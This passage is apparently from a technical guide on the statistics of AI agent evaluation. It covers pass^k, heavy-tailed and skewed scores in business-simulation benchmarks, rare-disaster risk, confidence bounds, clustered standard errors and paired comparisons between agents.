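Pooling instead makes the standard error too small if the evaluator wants to know how the agent would do on new tasks of the same kind, because five runs of one task give little information about other tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran language models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.50% of its runs. Pooling all 10,140 runs would give a standard error of 0.47 points, while the team's own figure, measured across tasks, is 1.91.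 These figures imply a standard error of only about 0.2 points for repeating the same tasks, so the pooled figure is too large for that purpose.

Uneven run counts across tasks bias the pooled pass rate. If an agent passes an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, eight runs of the first and two of the second give an expected pooled rate of 0.74, although the average over tasks is 0.50. The search system in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) picks agents by the 5% Beta quantile, and the paper shows that the pooled rate approaches the task average under balanced sampling. Weighting the tasks removes the bias, but the bound's coverage can still fall below the intended level. In one of Liu and Kott's simulations with weighted groups of 10, 10 and 30 observations, the coverage of even the exact bound fell to 87.8%.

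### pass^k measures consistency

Agent benchmarks often report another number that is lower than the pass rate, and it is easy to mistake for a cautious estimate. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It differs from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For one task with c passes in n runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only passes:

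C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Nine passes in ten give a pass^3 of 84/120, or 0.70.

The lower bound approaches the pass rate as runs accumulate, because the uncertainty shrinks. More testing doesn't bring pass^k, the probability that k runs all pass, closer to the pass rate, because an agent that fails one run in ten keeps failing at that rate.

| Record | Pass rate | Wilson bound, λ = 1.645 | pass^3 |
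|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

On a single task, pass^k ranks agents in the same order as their true pass rates. Over many tasks, it can differ between agents with the same average pass rate. One agent might pass every task 80% of the time, while another always passes 80% of the tasks and never passes the rest. Both have an average pass rate of 0.80, but pass^5 is 0.33 for the first and 0.80 for the second.

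Real agents differ in this way too. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed 47.53% of tasks in all 20 runs, while Kimi-K3 passed only 17.60% in all 20, despite a pass rate of 57.37%. *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the pass rate to separate consistency from ability. By that measure, Claude Opus 5 scores 0.71 and Kimi-K3 0.31, a much wider gap than the one between their pass rates. The average can still hide changes on individual tasks, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds paired statistical tests to detect which tasks became more or less reliable.

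pass^k is itself an estimate, and from few runs a very noisy one. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight passes in ten, for which the formula puts pass^8 at 2.2%, and reads this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true pass rate is 0.8, that chance is 16.8%. With ten runs the estimate can only be 0 for seven passes or fewer, 2.2% for eight, 20% for nine and 100% for ten. It is right on average over many repeats of the experiment, but any one value can be far off. Even that requires runs that don't affect one another, which, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, means that earlier attempts must leave nothing behind that changes later ones.

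For a cautious estimate of an agent's consistency on one task, measured by pass^k, an evaluator can raise a lower bound on the pass rate to the kth power. With nine passes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 0.70. The exact 95% lower bound on the pass rate is 0.606, and cubing it gives a lower bound on pass^3 of about 0.22.

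## What do skewed and heavy-tailed outcomes do to the penalty?

A pass-or-fail score can't go below 0 or above 1, so no single run can move the average very far. Many agents are scored on measures without these limits, such as the money left after a year of running a simulated company, and a few extreme runs can account for most of the average. Statisticians call such outcomes heavy-tailed, and also skewed when the extremes lie mostly on one side. The standard error, and therefore the penalty, then depends on which extremes the runs happened to include.

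### Skew ties the penalty to luck

For normal scores, a candidate's sample mean and its standard deviation s are independent. Skew links them, and the link has an exact size. The third central moment, μ₃, is the average cubed distance of a run from the true mean. It is positive when the long tail is on the high side and negative when it is on the low side. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. For the sample mean and the sample variance s², it is

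Cov(mean, s²) = μ₃/n

To derive this, measure every score from the true mean, so that the average run is 0. Then (n − 1)·s² equals the sum of the squared scores minus n times the squared sample mean. Multiply both parts by the sample mean and work out their averages:

- In the product of the sample mean and the sum of squares, terms that mix two different runs average to zero, because the runs are independent. The remaining terms average μ₃.
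- The cube of the sample mean averages μ₃/n², and n times that is μ₃/n.

The difference is μ₃ − μ₃/n, and dividing by n − 1 gives μ₃/n.

Zhang's *Covariance of Sample Mean and Sample Standard Deviation* extends the result to s itself. With many runs, the correlation between the mean and s is approximately γ/√(κ + 2), where γ = μ₃/σ³ is the skewness and κ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. An exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail, has a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, so the correlation is about 0.71.

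When outcomes have a long upper tail, a lucky set of runs tends to have a large penalty, which offsets the luck. With a long lower tail, a lucky set is one that missed the bad outcomes, so its mean is high and its penalty is small, and both raise the lower bound.

This changes the finding from the earlier section on few runs that the penalty could only make the ranking of equally variable candidates noisier. Suppose the candidates' scores all have the same exponential shape and differ only by a constant. With 25 runs each and λ = 1.645, the lower-bound score has about 0.56 times the variance of the plain mean, making it as precise as a mean from 45 runs. If the shape is flipped so that the long tail is on the low side, the variance is 1.9 times that of the mean, and the score is only as precise as a mean from 13 runs.

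Skew also changes how often the bound is too high. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, derive the effect for A/B tests, the experiments in which websites compare two versions of a page on different users. Applied to one candidate at λ = 1.645, their approximation puts the chance that the bound is too high at

5% − 11% · γ/√n

With 25 runs, a nominal 95% lower bound exceeds the true mean about 1% of the time for the exponential distribution and about 9% of the time for its mirror image. Keeping this error rate within one percentage point of 5% takes about 121·γ² runs, where γ is the skewness, or nearly 500 runs at a skewness of 2.

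When an evaluator puts the bound on the difference between a challenger and an incumbent, their skews cancel if both have the same number of runs, variance and skewness. Unequal run counts prevent this. Gong and colleagues simulated two identical groups with a long upper tail, one of 1,250 users and the other of 250. A two-sided 5% test should wrongly favour each group 2.5% of the time. It favoured the larger group 5.0% of the time and the smaller one 1.2%. The total error rate was 6.2%, close to the intended 5%, so a check of the overall false-alarm rate would have missed most of the problem.

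A new agent usually has fewer runs than the incumbent, so the test is too strict with it when rare, very high scores skew the results and too lenient when rare, very low scores do.

### Candidates whose value lies in rare jackpots

Suppose one candidate scores 10 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, for a true mean of 1, while another scores 0.8 every time. After five runs each, ranking by the mean picks the better candidate if it scores 10 at least once, which happens 41% of the time. At λ = 1, it must score 10 at least twice, which happens 8% of the time. At λ = 1.645, it must do so at least three times, which happens less than 1% of the time. Even if the estimates matched the true mean and standard deviation exactly, the better candidate would need about 225 runs to rank first at λ = 1 and about 610 at λ = 1.645.

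Something close to this occurs in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a business simulation in which agents run a software start-up for 500 simulated days, beginning with $1 million. The score is the cash left at the end, and bankruptcy stops the run. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one of its three runs with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two, both around day 190.

One model made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. If each bankruptcy counts as zero, its mean and standard error are both $3.8 million, so its lower-bound score is $0 at λ = 1 and −$2.4 million at λ = 1.645. Four other models went bankrupt in all three runs. They have a mean of zero and no penalty, so they rank above the first model at λ = 1.645. The benchmark's own table instead lists each model's best run, so one lucky run counts in full.

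Scoring in these business simulations builds in an upper tail because losses stop at bankruptcy while profits have no fixed limit. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which gave 18 models five simulated years each, a run ends after ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance and still counts in the average. *AhaBench* (2026) reports one agent whose five runs averaged a final balance of +$495, although some of them had gone bankrupt. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a leaderboard that also uses the mean of five runs, in which agents run a vending machine for a simulated year. A buyer can't tell from the average alone whether an agent is mediocre every time or usually fails and occasionally does very well.

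*Business Arena* (2026) gives enough data to see how the penalty affects real agents. Fifteen models each ran a trading company ten times, starting with $80,000. The table shows the top three models and one weaker model, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | λ = 1 | λ = 1.645 | Runs ending at or above $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 188.5 | 66.6 | 167.4 | 153.8 | 9 of 10 |
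| GPT-5.6 Sol | 168.9 | 47.2 | 153.9 | 144.3 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 164.2 | 34.1 | 153.4 | 146.4 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 89.4 | 51.0 | 73.3 | 62.9 | 3 of 10 |

Fable 5 passes GPT-5.6 Sol at λ = 1.13 but would need λ = 2.36 to pass Gemini. Qwen made a profit on average, but only because of a few good runs, since seven of its ten runs lost money. The penalty lowers its score below the starting capital. This lower score is a fair warning to someone who will run the company once, but it is too harsh for an investor who could fund a hundred such companies and earn the average.

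In *Business Arena*, differences between models accounted for about 63% of the variance of a single run, and variation between runs of the same model accounted for the rest. *Business Arena* also split each model's ten runs at random into two halves, and both halves produced the same top three models 98.7% of the time. Some comparisons can therefore be reliable even when outcomes are heavy-tailed. All the runs used one simulated market, though, so these figures don't show how the models would rank in another.

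Large swings also occur on bounded scales. Scores on the expense-reimbursement task from the first section lie between 0 and 1, and *SaaS-Bench* reports three runs of the task for each of several models.

| Model | Run scores | Mean | λ = 1 | λ = 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

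Gemini matched Doubao in two runs and beat it by 0.60 in the third, yet it ranks below Doubao at λ = 1.645. On a personnel task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.00, 0.21 and 0.68. The benchmark's makers picked these cases to show how much scores can vary between runs, so the cases aren't typical. Across the benchmark, keeping the best of three attempts raised the average score of four models by about 8 points over a single attempt.

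One small early error can cause swings this large. In one task, an agent entered a customer as a person instead of a company. The check on that entry was worth 1 point of 33, but the agent lost 10 points because the invoices and payments belonged to the wrong customer.

### Disasters that the runs missed

Now take a candidate that scores 1 in 95% of runs and −20 in the other 5%. Its true mean is 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05. Five runs can turn out in these ways:

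| Disasters in five runs | Chance | Mean | λ = 1 | λ = 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.4% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20.4% | −3.2 | −7.4 | −10.1 |
| 2 | 2.1% | −7.4 | −12.5 | −15.9 |

More than three-quarters of the time, the candidate scores a perfect 1 with no penalty at any λ, the same result as passing every run.

Suppose the alternative is a safe candidate that always scores 0.5. With five runs, the penalty never changes the choice. The dangerous candidate wins under either rule if no disaster appears, and loses under either rule if one does, because its mean falls far below 0.5. The penalty starts to help only when there are enough runs for the mean to stay above 0.5 despite a disaster. With 59 runs that include one disaster, the mean is 0.64 and the lower-bound score at λ = 1.645 is 0.06, so the safe candidate wins only if the penalty is applied. One disaster in 59 runs happens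 15% of the time.

The bound's coverage also improves slowly. With five runs it is 23%, because every clean record puts the bound too high. With 59 runs, the chance of a clean record is just under 5%, but a record with one disaster also puts the bound above −0.05, so coverage is still only about 80%.

Choosing among several candidates makes this worse. If ten candidates all have this flaw, some will almost certainly complete five runs without showing it, and the winner will be one of those.

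If an evaluator knows how bad a disaster can be, they can use the exact bound for pass-or-fail results. Five clean runs out of five are compatible with a disaster rate of up to 45%. If a clean run scores 1 and a disaster scores −20, the lower bound on the true mean is 0.549 − 0.451 × 20, or about −8.5. The bound rises above zero only after 62 clean runs. For many agents, testing the situations likely to cause disasters will take less effort than waiting for one to turn up in ordinary runs.

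Rare failures of this kind do occur. The original Vending-Bench found that "all models have runs that derail", as quoted in The Decoder. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or fell into loops from which they rarely recovered. In the simulation they could lose only the vending machine's money, but an agent with access to a company's accounts may have no such limit.

### When the runs alone can't give a bound

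λ gets its stated coverage from the central limit theorem, under which averages become normal as runs accumulate. The usual version of the theorem requires a finite variance. Some distributions have a finite mean but an infinite variance, such as one in which the chance of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5. With such a distribution, s keeps growing as runs accumulate, and halving the typical error of the mean takes eight times as many runs instead of the usual four. The ratio of the error to the standard error never becomes normal, so λ = 1.645 doesn't give 95% coverage even after a million runs.

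Resampling the runs doesn't solve the problem. *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) cites a proof that the ordinary bootstrap fails when the variance is infinite, and notes that two modified versions can also be quite unreliable.

A finite variance is no guarantee either if it can be arbitrarily large. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no method can give a useful confidence bound for the mean under very weak assumptions. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the three conditions on the family of distributions that the evaluator considers possible:

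- Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
- Every number is the mean of some distribution in the family.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the family is also in the family.

The set of all distributions with finite variance meets these conditions. For any such set, a lower bound that has 95% coverage for every distribution in the set must equal minus infinity at least 95% of the time, for every candidate.

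A more extreme version of the disaster example shows why. Suppose one candidate scores 1 in every run, and another does the same except for a one-in-a-million chance in each run of scoring −1 billion. The second candidate's true mean is about −999. In 100 runs, the two produce identical records 99.99% of the time, so any method that gives the first a lower bound of 0.9 nearly always gives the second the same bound. Making the disaster rarer and more severe can lower the true mean without limit, and the records become no easier to tell apart.

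A useful lower bound on an agent's mean score requires an assumption about the worst case that comes from outside the data. Knowing the lowest possible score is enough, because outcomes the runs missed can then lower the mean by only a limited amount, but knowing only the highest possible score is not. Chen shows the corresponding result for upper bounds, that scores known only to be at least zero allow no useful upper bound on their mean. So when a simulation stops at bankruptcy, an evaluator can calculate a valid lower bound on an agent's average balance, but not a useful upper bound.

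### Bounds and averages that assume less

If the evaluator knows both the lowest and the highest possible score, the empirical Bernstein bound is valid for any distribution and any number of runs from two up. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, introduced its modern form. For scores between 0 and 1, the lower bound is

mean − s · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

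where δ is the allowed chance of error. At 95% confidence, ln(2/δ) = ln 40 = 3.69, so the middle term is the usual penalty with λ = 2.72. The last term covers what the runs may have missed, and it doesn't vanish when all the runs agree.

With five runs that last term is 2.15, more than twice the width of the scale, so the bound is uninformative. The term falls below 1 at ten runs and below 0.1 at 88. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes a refinement that replaces n − 1 with n once there are at least five runs, but the term is still 1.72 at five runs. The term grows in proportion to the width of the scale. In the disaster example the scores span 21 points, and the bound rises above zero only after 182 clean runs, three times as many as with the exact bound.

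When every candidate has the same number of runs, the last term is the same for all and doesn't affect the ranking, so the method amounts to an ordinary lower-bound ranking with a large λ. It therefore suits someone who needs a guaranteed floor and has at least a hundred runs. Maurer and Pontil also support ranking with a variance penalty, and show that in some situations it reduces the loss from a wrong choice at a rate of 1/n, compared with 1/√n when choosing by the average. These rates describe large samples, so they are little help with five runs.

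Median of means needs no limits on the scores, only a finite variance. The evaluator splits the n runs into k equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a group's average misses the true mean by more than twice its own standard error at most a quarter of the time. The median can miss by that much only if at least half the groups do. With nine groups the chance of that is below 5%, so at 95% confidence the error is at most

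2σ · √(9/n) = 6σ/√n

That is about three times as wide as the usual interval for normal scores, and it requires the true σ, which heavy tails make hard to estimate. The guarantee also requires at least nine runs.

A trimmed mean drops the g highest and g lowest runs and averages the rest. Its standard error is

s_w / ((1 − 2g/n) · √n)

where s_w is the standard deviation after each dropped run has been replaced by the nearest score that was kept. With five runs and g = 1, only three scores remain. If the tails are symmetric, trimming can greatly reduce noise and the trimmed mean still estimates the true mean.

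With skewed scores, both methods can discard the runs that matter. In the disaster example, 45 runs in nine groups of five give a median of means of exactly 1 about 97% of the time. This is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the estimate will be within about 4 points of the true mean. Dropping the two highest and two lowest of 20 runs gives a trimmed mean of 1 about 92% of the time. If the evaluator keeps trimming a tenth from each end, adding runs makes a result of 1 more likely, even though the true mean is −0.05. The same methods would remove GPT-5.6 Sol's $11.3 million. A robust average is suitable when the extremes are measurement errors, such as those caused by a crashed server, but misleading when they are part of what the agent does.

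Averaging the logarithms of the scores also reduces the influence of a long upper tail, but it changes the target from the ordinary mean to the geometric mean. If an agent doubles its money half the time and halves it otherwise, the ordinary mean of its multipliers is 1.25 and the geometric mean is 1. The geometric mean is the right target for an owner who reinvests everything from one run in the next. It also suits ratios such as speed-ups, where twice as fast and half as fast should cancel. The ordinary mean is right for an owner who runs many copies in parallel and adds up the profits.

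A bankrupt run scores zero, which has no logarithm. The usual fix is to add a constant to every score and subtract it at the end, but the result then depends heavily on the constant. For the three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the geometric mean is about $220 with a constant of $1, $21,000 with $1,000, and $1.3 million with $1 million.

### Outstanding runs and outstanding candidates

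When the scores from repeated runs are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is weak evidence about the candidate. True quality can also be heavy-tailed across candidates, with most changes to an agent doing almost nothing and a few helping enormously. An extreme score is then more believable.

Azevedo, Deng and colleagues found this pattern in about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing (*A/B Testing*, 2018). True quality was so heavy-tailed that its variance appeared to be infinite. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) works out what that implies for shrinkage. Using a prior close to the Bing estimates, it reports how large a measured gain must be for the posterior mean to cover a given cost of adopting the change. The table converts these thresholds to standard errors.

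| Measured gain | Posterior mean | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2.39 | 0.45 | 1.94 |
| 3.61 | 2.23 | 1.38 |

With a normal prior, the correction keeps growing as the measured gain grows, but with this heavy-tailed prior it rises and then falls. A gain of 2.39 standard errors, which most researchers would call significant, shrinks by four-fifths because changes that good are rare and lucky draws are common. A gain of 3.61 standard errors shrinks by less than two-fifths. A penalty with λ = 1.645 subtracts the same amount from both, which is too little from the smaller gain and too much from the larger.

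Fat tails in quality also favour testing more candidates fewer times each, since even a small test can reveal a huge improvement. In the model Azevedo and colleagues use, this depends on whether the third moment of true quality is finite.

The calculations for Bing assume normal errors, which is reasonable because a typical experiment there averages over 20 million users. Someone with five runs of an agent can't assume this and has to work out whether a high score came from a rare good agent or a rare lucky run. Suppose one candidate in 100 scores 6 on every run, while the others score 6 on 2% of runs and 0 on the rest. A candidate that scores 6 on its first run has only a 34% chance of being the one that always does. If the others scored 6 only once in 10,000 runs, the chance would be 99%.

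An evaluator who doesn't know the jackpot rate can check that the high score didn't come from breaking the rules, then run the candidate again. In the example with 2% jackpots, a second score of 6 raises the chance from 34% to 96%.

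## Which variation should the standard error measure?

Running a candidate again on the same tasks shows how much its score depends on chance, but not how well it would do on different tasks. An evaluator has to decide which kinds of variation the standard error should include before subtracting a multiple of it.

### The parts of a score

*Generalizability theory*, a method from psychological testing, splits each score into parts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies it to benchmarks that a language model grades. Leaving the grader aside, the model is

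score = overall average + candidate quality + task difficulty + candidate-by-task interaction + run noise

Candidate quality is what the evaluator wants to compare. The other three parts obscure it, and they shrink in different ways.

| Part | Example | More runs of the same tasks | More tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Every candidate struggles with one tangled codebase | No effect | Shrinks |
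| Interaction | One candidate is unusually good at database tasks | No effect | Shrinks |
| Run noise | A candidate passes a task once and fails it the next time | Shrinks | Shrinks |

Suppose each candidate runs T tasks n times each, and the three parts have variances V_task, V_int and V_run, equal for both candidates. The squared standard errors are:

| Question | One candidate's mean | Difference between two candidates on the same tasks |
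|---|---|---|
| How good on these tasks? | V_run/(Tn) | 2V_run/(Tn) |
| How good on new tasks? | (V_task + V_int)/T + V_run/(Tn) | 2V_int/T + 2V_run/(Tn) |

Task difficulty drops out of the difference because it affects both candidates equally.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this separation of task variation from run noise to language-model evaluation. In his example, scores are pass or fail and the tasks' true pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance of the mean by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of tasks.

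A model that grades the answers adds another source of error, since it may favour one candidate's style on every task. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that this error can be reduced only by adding judges, not by adding tasks.

### Better on these tasks or better on new ones

If a company's agent prepares the same fifty reports every month, the company only needs to know how well it does on those fifty, so the standard error should measure only the variation between runs. Most evaluators, however, use a benchmark to predict performance on other work. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the given questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar new ones "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST, two models can differ significantly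 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes two models answering the same 100 true-or-false questions. One always gets 50 right and the other always gets 52, so the second is certainly better on those questions. On another 100 questions of the same kind, either could score higher, because each model's count typically varies by about 5 from one set of questions to another. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench's published intervals for including only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions.

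The standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified also reflect only the variation between runs. Their ten runs of Devstral-2 in nano-agent give a standard error of 0.35 points for those 500 tasks. The standard error for new tasks of the same kind is about 1.9 points, and more runs would barely reduce it.

A benchmark can report both the variation between runs and the variation between tasks. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on engineering design, ran one agent three times on 26 tasks. It gives an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for those tasks and calculates a separate one that also resamples the tasks.

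### Why 500 tasks run five times are not 2,500 results

Suppose a candidate attempts each of 500 tasks five times and passes half of the 2,500 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/2,500), or 1.0 percentage point. If the tasks' pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example, the correct standard error is 0.8 points for repeated runs on the same tasks and 1.5 points for runs on new tasks.

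The pooled standard error is too large if the agent will be rerun on the same tasks and too small if it will be run on new ones, as with the pooled pass rates in the section on pass-or-fail results.

Miller's correction for new tasks is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. With N results in total, it is

SE²(clustered) = SE²(pooled) + (1/N²) · Σ (scoreᵢ − mean)(scoreⱼ − mean)

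where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different runs of the same task. If a task's runs tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. With equal run counts there is a simpler way to get almost the same answer: average each task's runs, then divide the standard deviation of the T task averages by √T.

The correction multiplies the pooled standard error by about √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between tasks. In the example ρ is one-third, so the factor is 1.53.

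Real tasks are often more sharply divided into easy and impossible. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that ran 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. It failed 83 tasks in all eight runs and solved ten in all eight. For one session's pass rate of about 20%, the pooled standard error is 1.75 points, but the standard error from run noise on those tasks is only 1.01 points. The same figures imply a standard error of about 3.0 points for new tasks.

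Tasks can also come in related groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering by passage roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, attributes this increase to repeated answers to one question, but Miller measured it for shared passages.

Agent tasks may be grouped by software repository or template. In *NetConfArena* (2026), a benchmark of network configuration tasks, a task's subcategory and template together explained a median of 37.5% of the variance in scores. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 40 repositories with ten tasks each. They found at least one false difference in 18.8% of trials when they treated the tasks as independent, compared with 3.5% when they clustered by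 repository.

An evaluator should cluster the standard error by the largest group of related tasks. This can leave few independent groups. For example, SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks come from only 12 repositories, so a standard error clustered by repository is itself a rough estimate.

### Why separate bounds waste information

When two candidates share tasks, an evaluator can subtract one candidate's score from the other's on each task. Suppose an incumbent A and a challenger B are tested under the same five conditions, which could be tasks, seeds that set up a simulated market, or subsets of examples used to score prompts.

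| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 55 | 55 | 5.0 |
| B | 53 | 62 | 44 | 72 | 59 | 58 | 4.7 |
| B − A | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

With the t multiplier for five results (2.13), the separate lower bounds are 44.3 for A and 48.1 for B. B's bound is far below A's mean, so the separate bounds are no evidence that B is better. The paired difference has a 95% lower bound of 2.05, which is strong evidence that B is better.

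The conditions cause nearly all of the variation, and they affect A and B alike. In general,

SE²(difference) = SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2r · SE(A) · SE(B)

where r is the correlation between the two candidates' scores across conditions. Here r is 0.998. Leaving out the last term would give a standard error of 6.8 instead of 0.45.

Real agents are less closely matched. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example says it falls by a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

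Pairing removes the variation caused by task difficulty but leaves the noise between each candidate's runs, so it works best together with repeated runs. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them. With one run each and no pairing, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

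Sharing a random seed helps only if the seed fixes something both candidates face, such as the same simulated customers. Giving two different models the same sampling seed does not make the random variation in their outputs match.

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap has the same weakness as comparing separate bounds. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of leaderboards graded by language models, avoids this check because it ignores the correlation and produces too many ties.

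### A bound on the paired difference

For deciding whether to replace an incumbent, the best default is a lower bound on the paired difference:

1. Average each candidate's runs on each task.
2. Subtract the incumbent's average from the challenger's, task by task.
3. Divide the standard deviation of these differences by √T to get the standard error.
4. Switch if the mean difference minus λ standard errors is above zero, or above the smallest gain worth having.

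If the tasks come in groups, the standard error in step 3 must be clustered by group. With few tasks or groups, λ should be the t multiplier.

This bound applies to new tasks, since the differences contain both interaction and run noise. For the same tasks only, the evaluator needs at least two runs per task and computes

SE² = (1/T²) · Σ (s²(A) + s²(B))/n

where the sum is over tasks and each s² is the variance between a candidate's runs of that task.

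Pairing is impossible when a leaderboard publishes only totals, when the candidates ran different tasks, when each customer deals with only one agent, or when the records don't show which result belongs to which task. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents recover from failed attempts. When the researchers shuffled each recovery method's results among the saved starting points, 8% to 13% of the conclusions changed, even though each method kept the same set of results overall.

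In these cases the evaluator has to use the unpaired standard error of the difference, which is usually larger, so the test misses more real improvements. Old incumbent scores are a poor substitute for new runs, because servers and tools may have changed since. *Contain, Conform, Compare* avoided relying on old scores by running the baseline in the same job queue as the candidates every time.

Pairing widens the margin slightly when scores are unrelated across conditions. With five conditions, the margin is about 15% wider because the t multiplier is 2.13 for paired scores and 1.86 for unpaired ones.

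### Close ranks on agent leaderboards

Even paired tests don't separate most closely ranked agents on public leaderboards. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the top ten agents on three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, two leading agents stood apart from the rest, but no two agents with adjacent ranks differed significantly. The SWE-bench test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, but the top ten spanned only 3.6 points.

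Faulty grading adds an error that more runs can't remove. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. Correcting the results reversed the order of 8 of 18 pairs of neighbouring agents in the top 30, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Dong and colleagues conclude that the order of neighbouring agents is noise.

Ranks also depend on which population of tasks the score should represent. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) gave each SWE-bench Verified repository equal weight, which moved some scores by up to 12 points. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 had either a score difference whose interval included zero or a gap below 2 points. When the intervals were made wide enough to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no pair could be reliably ranked.

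Variation between runs alone can make a ranking uncertain. In *The Agentic Observer Hackathon* (2026), teams' agents planned simulated astronomical surveys, and three runs counted on each of four fixed tasks. Only 18 of the 101 pairs of teams next to each other in the ranking differed by more than 1.96 combined standard errors. The 90% intervals for the top ten teams' ranks spanned at most two places, while the median span for teams ranked 31 to 60 was 20.

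### Splitting a budget between tasks and repeats

For a fixed total number of runs, the run-noise term in the formula for new tasks is the same however the runs are divided among tasks. The interaction term shrinks only with more tasks. The best plan is therefore to use as many tasks as possible and run each one once.

The table gives the smallest true gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. It uses Miller's sample-size formula, with evenly spread pass rates and a correlation of 0.5 between the candidates' true pass rates.

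| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per candidate | Detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 | 1 | 198 | 12.9 points |
| 198 | 5 | 990 | 7.7 points |
| 198 | 10 | 1,980 | 6.8 points |
| 198 | unlimited | unlimited | 5.7 points |
| 990 | 1 | 990 | 5.7 points |

In this example, V_run is four times V_int, so running 990 tasks once each gives the same standard error as running 198 tasks an unlimited number of times. Repeats make sense when there are no more suitable tasks or when new tasks are expensive to build. If a new task costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per task is about √(c · V_run/V_int). Here, if a new task costs as much as 25 runs, that number is ten.

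If only the existing tasks matter, some repeats are worthwhile because a single run per task gives no direct measure of run noise. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested this on records of 16 model configurations, each with five answers to 880 coding problems. They took one answer to every problem and a second answer to 220 of them, for a total of 1,100. Compared with drawing 1,100 answers at random, this gave narrower intervals for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. But on agent records in which each run could include up to two attempts, the intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 settings.

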